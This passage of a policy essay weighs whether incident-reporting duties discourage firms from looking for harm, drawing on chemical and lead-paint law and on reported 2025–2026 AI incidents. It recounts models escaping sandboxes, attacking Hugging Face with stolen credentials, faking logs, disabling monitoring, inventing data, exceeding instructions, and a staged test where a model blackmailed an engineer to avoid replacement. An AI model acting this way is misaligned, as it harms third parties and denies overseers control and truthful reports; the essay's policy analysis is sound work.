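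Companies also complained to EPA that its very high fines discouraged them from auditing old studies and reporting them. EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation of the law, but it created a one-time Compliance Audit Program. Companies could register between February 1 and May 2, 1991, then search their files and submit any overdue study. They would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. In return, EPA gave up further civil claims for late reporting of those studies. It could still penalize a company that wrongly left a study out, and it promised to pursue violations by companies that did not join.

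The cap on the penalty made the program most attractive to companies with the most studies to disclose, because after 67 human studies, or 167 others, each further study added nothing to the penalty. EPA (1991) later changed the terms to let companies with large archives ask for more time, and urged them to submit studies as they found them.

In the terms of the calculation, the program reduced the reporting cost for studies already in the files and kept a threat against concealing them. But a search of old files can find only completed studies. The overdue studies the program brought in were evidence that companies had been late to report results they held, but could not show how many tests companies had never run.

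In a smaller example, the electronics company Hewlett-Packard agreed after a 1998 complaint to audit its other facilities, under a settlement that limited its penalties for the whole audit to $600,000. It then submitted nine substantial-risk reports. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have led to a million-dollar enforcement action without the limit. The case shows that a company can find unreported risks when it has to look and knows the maximum penalty, but because the settlement required the audit, it is not evidence that limiting penalties would have been enough by itself.

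### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known case under section 8(e) concerns perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. In 2004, EPA filed two complaints against the company. According to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, the agency said that DuPont had failed to report information about PFOA's risks that it had held since at least 1981. DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently and admitted no liability.

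DuPont and EPA settled in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (Nakayama, 2005). EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* reports that seven of the eight counts were for violations of section 8(e). Four of the eight concerned information that EPA obtained only after it had begun its action.

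EPA learned of the withheld studies through a petition from the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, according to CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005). By then the earliest information at issue was more than two decades old. A penalty deters much less when it comes so late. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $16.5 million at the end of 2005 was worth about $5 million in 1981, before allowing for the chance that nobody would find out.

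DuPont found the information but did not report it. This supports the calculation's prediction that a company may keep quiet when exposure seems unlikely or distant, but not its prediction that a reporting duty stops companies from looking.

Other chemical companies do report. EPA posted 481 substantial-risk reports from industry in 2017, according to *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (Society of Environmental Journalists). A reporting duty triggered by discovery can therefore produce a steady flow of warnings, although we can't tell from this count how many more reports there would have been if companies had tested more.

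### Does toxics law reward ignorance?

Wagner argues in a 1997 article that companies do avoid looking for harm, and that American courts offer manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and impose a "penalty for knowledge". Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. If nobody has tested the chemical, the injured person usually has no case, and neither they nor the government is likely to pay for the research. A manufacturer that runs the tests may therefore create evidence that can be used against it.

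Careful testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer either. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was as thorough as the science of the time allowed. But not every state accepts this defense, and the injured person typically chooses where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short can also lose the defense, while the other side still has access to its unfavorable results.

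Wagner argues that reporting duties can add to the problem. A company that reports a bad result may face a demand for more tests or long proceedings over restrictions on its product, while a company with nothing to report is likely to avoid attention. Those tests and proceedings make reporting more expensive. Looking for harm was also expensive, since testing whether one chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s.

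Wagner's main numerical evidence comes from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. The study found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce. The estimates below come from a chart in her article.

| Type of chemical | Enough data for at least a partial health assessment | No toxicity information |
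|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 36% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 16% | 56% |
| Largely unregulated chemicals | 10–12% | 76–82% |

In a footnote, Wagner reports that a partial assessment is possible for 94 percent of pesticides but only about 10 percent of unregulated chemicals, a much larger gap than in the chart. The 94 percent figure must describe a different group of pesticides, because 38 percent of those in the chart have no toxicity information at all. The chart's smaller gap is the better one to cite.

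The gap suggests that legal testing requirements lead to more testing, because drugs and pesticides generally needed tests before sale. However, manufacturers might test drugs more even without a requirement, because people swallow them. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of a reporting duty, because it does not compare testing rates before and after section 8(e). Wagner lists other reasons for the lack of tests: buyers tend to assume that products are safe, competitors can use a safety result without paying for it, and managers may have left before any harm appears. She concludes that, at the very least, reporting duties do not encourage toxicity research on many products.

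EPA ordered few tests to fill the gap. *Chemical Regulation*, by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that companies were already selling 62,000 chemicals when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and that EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of them. GAO blamed the time and money EPA had to spend because the law made it responsible for obtaining the data. Companies did volunteer test data under a program for about 2,800 chemicals produced or imported in large volumes, though the industry had not agreed to provide data for over 200 high-volume chemicals. Companies under a reporting duty evidently can still supply information when a regulator asks for it, though a request may not get it from all of them.

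In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) later proposed changing liability rules so that corporations have to research the widespread harms they may be causing, as well as disclose what they already know.

Chemical companies probably have less reason to investigate their products' harms than AI developers have to investigate model misbehavior, because AI developers depend on their own models for their work. A manufacturer gains little commercially from learning that a solvent causes cancer thirty years after exposure. The two industries are more alike when a model's misbehavior harms strangers in ways that are hard to trace.

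### Lead paint in rented homes

American rules on lead paint look like a promising place to measure how a disclosure duty affects testing. Landlords and sellers of older homes have to disclose the lead paint they know about, but the rule does not require them to test for it, so an owner who never tests has less to disclose.

EPA enforcement can lead landlords to test large numbers of apartments for lead. The agency and the federal housing department accused Apartment Investment and Management Company, one of the country's largest property managers, of failing to warn tenants about possible lead hazards. The company agreed to test and clean up more than 130,000 apartments and paid a penalty of $129,580, or about $1 per apartment. Three Chicago landlords agreed to test and treat more than 10,000 apartments and paid about $90,000 in penalties. A St. Louis landlord failed to give a tenant the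 required lead information before she was bound by her lease. After moving in, she discovered that five of her young children had severe lead poisoning. The landlord's penalty was $29,700.

These cases do not show whether testing fell because of the disclosure rule. They contain no testing rates from before and after the rule took effect. A landlord who failed to warn tenants may have tested and kept quiet, never tested, or ignored the paperwork. The testing that followed happened because settlements required it.

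### Why avoidance is harder to observe than concealment

When a company finds a danger and hides it, it usually leaves evidence that an outsider could discover. The scientists who ran the study remember it, a laboratory has an invoice, and a copy may turn up in a lawsuit. If nobody ran the test, there is no result to leak, so publicized cases come disproportionately from companies that investigated. General Motors and Uber, discussed later in connection with relabeling, are also among them.

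Even when an investigator can show that a company did not test, the reason may be unclear. The company may have feared what it would have to report, thought the product safe, lacked the money, or assumed that another department was responsible. To blame the reporting duty, the investigator has to estimate how much the company would have tested without it. Larson and Capra could do this because they assigned some participants to a version in which everyone knew the facts, but legislatures rarely assign reporting duties to companies at random.

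Counts of substantial-risk reports cannot settle the matter, for the same reason a low count of AI incidents would be hard to interpret. Results of tests that found nothing alarming would help, but section 8(e) does not require companies to report them. For a time, outsiders could not count even the alarming results, because EPA stopped publishing the reports in January 2019. It began posting more than 1,300 of them three years later, after a lawsuit described in PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022).

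Researchers could measure the effect of a reporting duty directly by comparing how many activity logs AI developers searched, how thoroughly they searched them, and how many of the anomalies they followed up before and after the duty took effect. The duties in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Unless developers have kept records of their searches from before that date, researchers will have no baseline for judging whether the new laws led developers to search less.

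## Checking the calculation against what AI developers have done

Without a baseline, the evidence has to come from what developers publish about their own models and what other people find out. On a simple reading of the calculation, a developer should hide a damaging finding, or avoid making it, if it would lose more by publishing the finding than by hiding it. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless published damaging findings that no law required them to publish. But the most serious known case came to light because the victim noticed it, and California has accused OpenAI of refusing to give details of other cases.

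### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gives OpenAI's account of what happened next.

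The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Its only link to the outside was an internal OpenAI service that fetched software libraries from public repositories. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. From there they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because its systems might hold the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

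About 1,200 agents, meaning copies of the models working on their own, found a message board that other agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They also faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down without help and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and disclosed its role on July 21. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Lawyers can dispute that conclusion because of the faked logs, but it meant that the state's reporting law had produced no warning. The public learned the details from Hugging Face,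 OpenAI and researchers to whom OpenAI gave access.

Those researchers, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, according to Mission Local, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is not enough to determine whether OpenAI had earlier chosen not to follow up a warning sign.

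### Damaging findings that developers chose to publish

The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic had a comparable case in April. A researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went beyond the challenge by building a route to the wider internet.

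In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a firm that is free to choose publishes its good results and withholds its bad ones. These developers published bad results anyway, possibly in part because a report of misbehavior also shows that the developer was monitoring its models, which some customers and employees value. A car maker that reports a faulty brake gets less credit for checking, because buyers already expect it to test brakes.

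Publishing can still bring a developer bad press, as it did for Anthropic in May 2025. Its safety assessment of the model Claude Opus 4 described a staged test in which the model received information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Headlines about a blackmailing AI followed, often with little explanation of how artificial the test was. Some critics treated the finding as proof that Anthropic had built something dangerous, while others dismissed it as hype. Observers worried that other developers would respond by disclosing less.

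The accusation of hype seems to have influenced at least one later decision. According to the AI commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI kept its report on the paused model off its official account because it feared that people would see the report as self-promotion. But OpenAI did publish the report, and it was candid. The backlash may have changed how developers publicize their findings more than whether they publish them, although this record would not include findings that a developer withheld after watching Anthropic's experience.

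### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misalignment, along with six new cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including instructions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
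- During training, the model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for company earnings searched GitHub for leaked API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and used one that it found. When it still could not find the earnings, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, in October and January, without asking the user.
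- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

None of these cases seems to demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, which California's deception clause requires. Outsiders also could not have seen most of them. They are therefore better evidence against the simple prediction than the July 21 disclosure, which came after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

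Under the new procedure, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a "minor investigation" within 12. A "larger investigation", generally for complex cases involving other companies, takes longer. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons, or to give another party time to fix a flaw. An employee whose managers decide against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

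Twelve business days is about 16 calendar days, slightly longer than California's 15. But OpenAI's voluntary procedure is more demanding than the law in that its reports are public, while California's are confidential. Fried and Sabin also report that OpenAI promises to favor transparency when unsure how significant an incident is.

However, OpenAI decides what qualifies, and the procedure starts only when somebody notices a problem. It is therefore a discovery trigger, but one that OpenAI imposed on itself, with no fine for missing a target. A manager who wants to delay an embarrassing case can argue that it needs a larger investigation. An employee who disagrees with her manager can appeal to senior leadership, but this doesn't help if she also disagrees with the leadership.

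The first six cases also took a long time to become public. The earliest dates from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI may have found it quickly and not disclosed it, or found it much later while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. An outsider would need the date of discovery as well as the date of the incident to know which happened.

### Incidents that other people revealed

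Some evidence fits the prediction that developers investigate too little or keep quiet. In early September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local notes that OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident. Either OpenAI knew about the hijacking in May and kept quiet for months, or its monitoring missed it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Ignoring signs could be willful blindness, while missing them could result from poor monitoring or busy staff. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This claim is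 embarrassing for OpenAI but also convenient, because the company could not have concealed a loss of control it did not know about.

Even if OpenAI did ignore warnings, a reporting duty may not have been the reason. The Attorney General blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A developer in a hurry has a motive to ignore warnings whether or not it has a duty to report.

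A finding can also lead to delays and repairs before anyone reports it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a journalist that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The remark appears in a commentary by thezvi, which also mentions a two-week pause in training the model Astra and a larger training run that remained on hold. The calculation assumed that fixing a behavior costs nothing extra. If each finding instead leads to delays and repairs that cost 6, the gain from looking with no reporting duty is 0.1 × (10 − 6) − 0.5, or −0.1, the same as under a duty with a reporting cost of 6. Anyone who blames a reporting duty for a developer's failure to look has to separate the cost of reporting from the cost of delays and repairs. OpenAI's public pauses show that it sometimes accepts such delays.

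### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its precautions. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

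*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which, according to the California Attorney General, "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of attacks on other companies, but the complaint describes several further attacks, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and outside parties had each identified some of these attacks.

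The count of more than 80 incidents doesn't fully support either side of the argument about incentives. OpenAI must have investigated and kept some record of what it found to supply that number, so it was not simply avoiding knowledge, at least by the autumn. But the public has seen detailed accounts of only a fraction of those incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about every incident it knew of. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the company handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the allegation is true, OpenAI disclosed details only of the cases it selected.

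The state also used OpenAI's publications against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing this kind of research is dangerous, and legislators will have to decide whether to protect such findings.

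But the suit also makes it risky to reassure the public, since part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments that it did not have. A developer that publishes its failures promptly is harder to accuse of misleading people about them. A company that cares only about lawsuits might be safest publishing no failures, and no promises beyond the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

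The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and the accounts by Boone and Johnson do not mention an alleged breach of SB 53. A claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report the Hugging Face attack would also conflict with what the state's own official said in August. However, the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, so citing it does not rule out an argument based on SB 53. One allegation comes close to such an argument, because SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their published safety frameworks. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

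The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement, and the profits at stake could be much larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, court-ordered changes to how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

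OpenAI replied that since the attack it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behavior. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the company's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and reporting framework. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and that the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

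### Why developers publish bad news

Some of the explanations cover more of the record than others. The table shows how each finding became public and who else could have revealed it.

| Finding | How it became public | Who else could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged test, 2025 | Anthropic published it | Only its staff |
| Hijacked German website, May 2026 | Reuters reported it | The website's owner |
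| Escaped model that posted to GitHub | OpenAI published it | Possibly people who saw the post |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Six cases of September 2026 | OpenAI published them | Mostly its staff, or investigators |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI told the Attorney General | Investigators, staff and some victims |

Outside detection explains OpenAI's July 21 disclosure well. Hugging Face had announced the attack and held evidence of it, so OpenAI faced a high chance of exposure if it stayed silent, which means g was close to 1. Hiding would probably have led to greater losses than admitting responsibility. The disclosure is therefore consistent with a developer that cares only about limiting its losses.

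The six cases of September are harder to explain this way, because an outsider could not have read the instructions in a model's training summaries. But by then OpenAI had reason to expect that investigators would ask for its records. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. California had also opened its investigation, which led to a subpoena at the end of September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A company that expects others to obtain its records may prefer to publish first and choose the wording. The Hugging Face attack had also already damaged OpenAI's reputation, so six smaller stories probably did less additional harm.

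Expected regulation may have added to these motives. On August 22, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). It had opposed the law a year earlier. When OpenAI released its framework, Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped to inform "shared standards and regulations". If the state copied a procedure that OpenAI already followed, OpenAI would need to do little to comply, while some of its competitors would have to build one. This is a plausible commercial reason to publish the framework, but a company frightened by its own models would make the same request.

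None of these pressures explains why Anthropic published its blackmail finding. It did so before SB 53 became law, when nobody had been harmed and no investigator was asking for it. Research culture is the more likely explanation. People who study misalignment want other researchers to know what they have found, and many took their jobs because they worry about the technology. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety. Employees like these may leave or talk if their company buries findings, which makes hiding them riskier even for executives who do not share their staff's concerns.

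Research culture therefore seems the best explanation for the early disclosures, while outside detection and the prospect of investigation explain much of what OpenAI published from July onward. These outside pressures are less reassuring for a legislator because they depend on a victim noticing the misbehavior or a state already asking questions.

The record also provides little evidence of how a broad reporting duty would affect the search for misbehavior. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, but the state did not think it covered even the Hugging Face attack. Developers were therefore close to having no duty to report, the case in the first row of the earlier table, where the calculation predicts that they will look. Under a duty that covered such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic might investigate just as hard, or their lawyers might start to influence which logs the companies search.

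### Interpreting a developer's silence

In July 2026, KQED found that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar. By September 9, Mission Local had reported that Meta had also publicized incidents, and that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

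The developers that said nothing may have had better containment, run fewer risky tests, failed to notice an escape, or noticed one and kept quiet. Pusateri's remark about "every major AI lab" suggests that some had unpublished findings. But he was defending his company against a lawsuit, and a lab can identify misalignment as a challenge without having had an escape.

OpenAI's history shows that outsiders can learn little about a developer's models from its silence. In early July, OpenAI's agents were outside their sandboxes and on the internet, but the company had announced nothing because, if its account is accurate, it did not know. To an outsider, OpenAI would have looked the same as a developer whose models had stayed in their sandboxes.

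Some invented figures show how weak a developer's silence can be as evidence that it has had no serious incident. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a developer has had one, a 90 percent chance that it notices if it has, and a 50 percent chance that it then tells the public. The chance of a disclosure after an incident is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. If the developer says nothing, the chance that it has had an incident falls only from 80 to about 69 percent. For a careless developer that notices just 20 percent of incidents and publishes half of those, it falls to about 78 percent. The careless developer's silence is almost no evidence that it has had no incident, but it looks the same as the other developer's silence.

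The public sees only the incidents that a developer both notices and publishes. A developer that notices 90 percent of its incidents and publishes half of those has the same public record, on average, as one that notices half and publishes 90 percent of those. The first needs a stronger reason to report, while the second needs to look harder. California's incident reports cannot help distinguish the two when the incidents fall outside the legal definition. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

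## Requiring developers to look

A legislature can remove the reward for ignorance in two ways. It can broaden the definition of knowledge so that developers must report what they would have learned with reasonable effort. Or it can impose a minimum testing duty, requiring developers to test and monitor their models to a set standard whatever the results. Broadening the definition takes less drafting, sometimes a single sentence, but it helps only when someone later discovers what the developer missed.

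### Four standards of knowledge

California uses the narrowest standard, actual discovery. Its deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which on a natural reading requires someone at the company to learn that it happened.

Reasonable belief, which Illinois uses and New York offers as an alternative to a formal determination, requires less certainty. The company's staff need only know facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe an incident has occurred, but the standard is not met until they know those facts.

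Constructive knowledge goes further, because the law treats a company as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. American health privacy rules already use this standard. Hospitals and insurers must notify patients after discovering a breach of their records, and the rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. California could define "discovering" the same way.

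The leading American case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. It argued that it had not known of SEB's patent.

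The Court ruled against it and set out two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, under which indifference to a known risk was enough. The case concerned federal patent law, so state courts are free to decide that "discovering" does not include willful blindness. A drafter who wants a statute to cover willful blindness should say so in the text.

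### The consumer-product rules

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, has long set deadlines for companies and treated them as knowing what they reasonably should have known ("constructive knowledge"). Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. The duty to report chemical risks has nearly the same wording.

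Under the commission's regulations, a firm has obtained the information once it reaches an employee who could be expected to understand its significance. The firm then has five working days to get the information to the person responsible for reporting. If it is unclear whether the problem is reportable, the firm may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. It then has 24 hours to report. The commission also treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check the complaints it received, so the firm gains no legal advantage by leaving complaints unread.

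The weakness of this precedent is that it relies on complaints. A customer whose toaster catches fire writes to the manufacturer and keeps a copy of the letter. When an AI model deceives its developer inside the developer's own systems, there may be no customer to write such a letter. A legislature that borrowed these rules would therefore have to specify which internal signals count as a complaint.

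### One unread flag under four standards

Suppose a frontier developer uses an AI monitor to read the transcripts of the coding model that rewrote its logging script and copied passwords. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the monitor flags the transcript as probable tampering with the company's controls. The flag goes into a queue, and nobody opens it. In September, a contractor finds the copied passwords in use and traces them back to the model. Assume the model's behavior meets every condition of the deception clause.

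The answer to when the duty to report arose depends on the standard, and sometimes on why nobody read the flag.

| Standard | Staff had a backlog | A manager who expected bad news told staff to leave the queue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actual discovery | September | Probably September |
| Reasonable belief | September, unless someone saw the alert | Possibly March, if the manager already knew enough |
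| Constructive knowledge | March, once a reasonable developer would have read it | March |
| Willful blindness | September | March |

A backlog doesn't meet the willful blindness standard because the staff did nothing deliberate to avoid this transcript and may have had no belief about it. The manager's case is clearer, but the state would have to prove what the manager believed. A vague worry that the queue might contain something awkward is not a belief that it is highly likely to. The manager would probably need to have heard from an engineer about this model or this kind of tampering.

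A reasonable belief standard lets the state act on strong but incomplete evidence, as when the engineer has read half the transcript and stopped. It helps the state less than its wording suggests, because if nobody has read any of the transcript, the company's employees have no facts to base a belief on. Only a constructive knowledge standard reliably covers the common case of a company that is too busy to check its own alarms.

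### Whether an AI monitor's flag is the company's knowledge

The results under the first two standards would change if the monitor's flag counted as the company's own knowledge. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees and other agents know about matters within their duties. An AI monitor does work that an employee might do, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. On this view, a company that receives a flag does not know what it says until someone there reads it, as with an unopened letter.

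Singapore's highest court dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court decided what a party to such a trade had known by looking at the programmer's state of mind when writing the software. For an AI monitor, the same approach would look at what the engineers who set it up expected a flag to mean. The comparison is loose because the trading software followed fixed rules, and engineers cannot predict an AI monitor's judgments as precisely.

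The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on how often the monitor flags transcripts wrongly. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts a month, ten of which contain serious tampering. It catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The company gets about 1,009 flags, and fewer than 1 percent of them are correct, so a single flag does not justify a reasonable belief that tampering occurred. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million, nine flags in ten would be correct, and a company that ignored a flag would be ignoring strong evidence of tampering.

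A rule that treated every flag as knowledge would therefore be a mistake, because it would require the company in the first case to report about a thousand false alarms, or encourage it to make the monitor less sensitive. But at ten minutes each, one employee could read all 1,009 flagged transcripts in about 168 hours, roughly a working month. It is reasonable to expect a company that trains frontier models to do this.

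A better rule would treat the flag as information received, which starts a review period. When that period ends, the law would treat the developer as knowing whatever a competent reader would have learned from the transcript. On the consumer-product timetable, counting from the flag, the developer would have until March 22 to pass the transcript to the right person and investigate it, and would have to report by March 23. This would give the developer time to weed out false alarms but no reason to leave flagged transcripts unread.

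### Why wider knowledge is not enough

Constructive knowledge does little to change the developer's calculation. In the earlier example, where the reporting cost was 6, the model had a 20 percent chance of having a reportable behavior, and that behavior had a 10 percent chance of surfacing if the developer did not search. The state would catch a violation only 2 percent of the time. At the $1 million maximum for a first violation, the expected penalty is 0.02, which raises the gain from looking from −0.1 to −0.08. The $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois would raise it to −0.04. A routine search would be worthwhile only if the penalty exceeded $5 million.

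The standard could also penalize the wrong company. Unless a court finds that any reasonable developer would have had a monitor, a developer that installed one and fell behind on reading its flags is in more legal danger than one that never installed a monitor and so has no unread flags. Courts might look at industry practice, and OpenAI says it widened the monitoring of its training runs in 2026. But a developer that expects its voluntary precautions to become the legal standard may hesitate to add more.

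A minimum testing duty avoids these problems because a developer violates it by not testing, even if its model never misbehaved. Nobody has to wait for an injury or a stolen password to enforce it. An inspector can establish a violation by asking for last month's test results and finding that there are none. Even a modest chance of such an inspection could create the expected penalty for not looking that the earlier calculation required.

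The deception clause exempts tests designed to elicit deception, so if a legislature required developers to run only those tests, they would produce no incident reports. The duty would have to include monitoring of ordinary internal use, training runs and tests of other abilities.

### The gap in California's internal-use summaries

*California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025) already requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The word "any" makes the duty depend on the developer having done an assessment, so a company has more to report with each assessment it does and may have nothing to send if it does none.

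Other parts of the same section fill some of the gap. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews these assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must follow their frameworks, so a developer that promised quarterly assessments and skipped them would be breaking the law. It also could not drop the promise secretly, because it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

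But the section does not set a minimum frequency, method or depth for the assessments. A framework could provide for one assessment a year, or one whenever senior staff judge a new model much more capable than the last. The Attorney General could argue that a duty to report every three months implies that there should be something to report, but the developer could reasonably reply that it may choose another schedule.

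Two further provisions provide limited help. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent of outsiders' involvement. Those summaries come too late if the company has already used the model internally for months, and the provision does not require them if the model is never released. The ban on materially false statements would make it risky for a developer to claim, without checking, that its internal use was safe, but would still allow it to say nothing.

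Illinois copied California's wording for the summaries, but its version seems to give the state's emergency management agency some say over the schedule, since updates must be "agreed upon by the Agency", according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. Most of the Illinois act takes effect in 2027, but the framework requirement does not take effect until 2028, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. For a year, Illinois will ask for summaries of assessments without requiring a framework that provides for them, although the largest developers will have one because of California's law.

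Arnold and Llerena's July 2026 warning about skipped assessments applies here. They still support requiring information about unreleased models, as long as the law sets minimum requirements for the assessments. They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding a problem.

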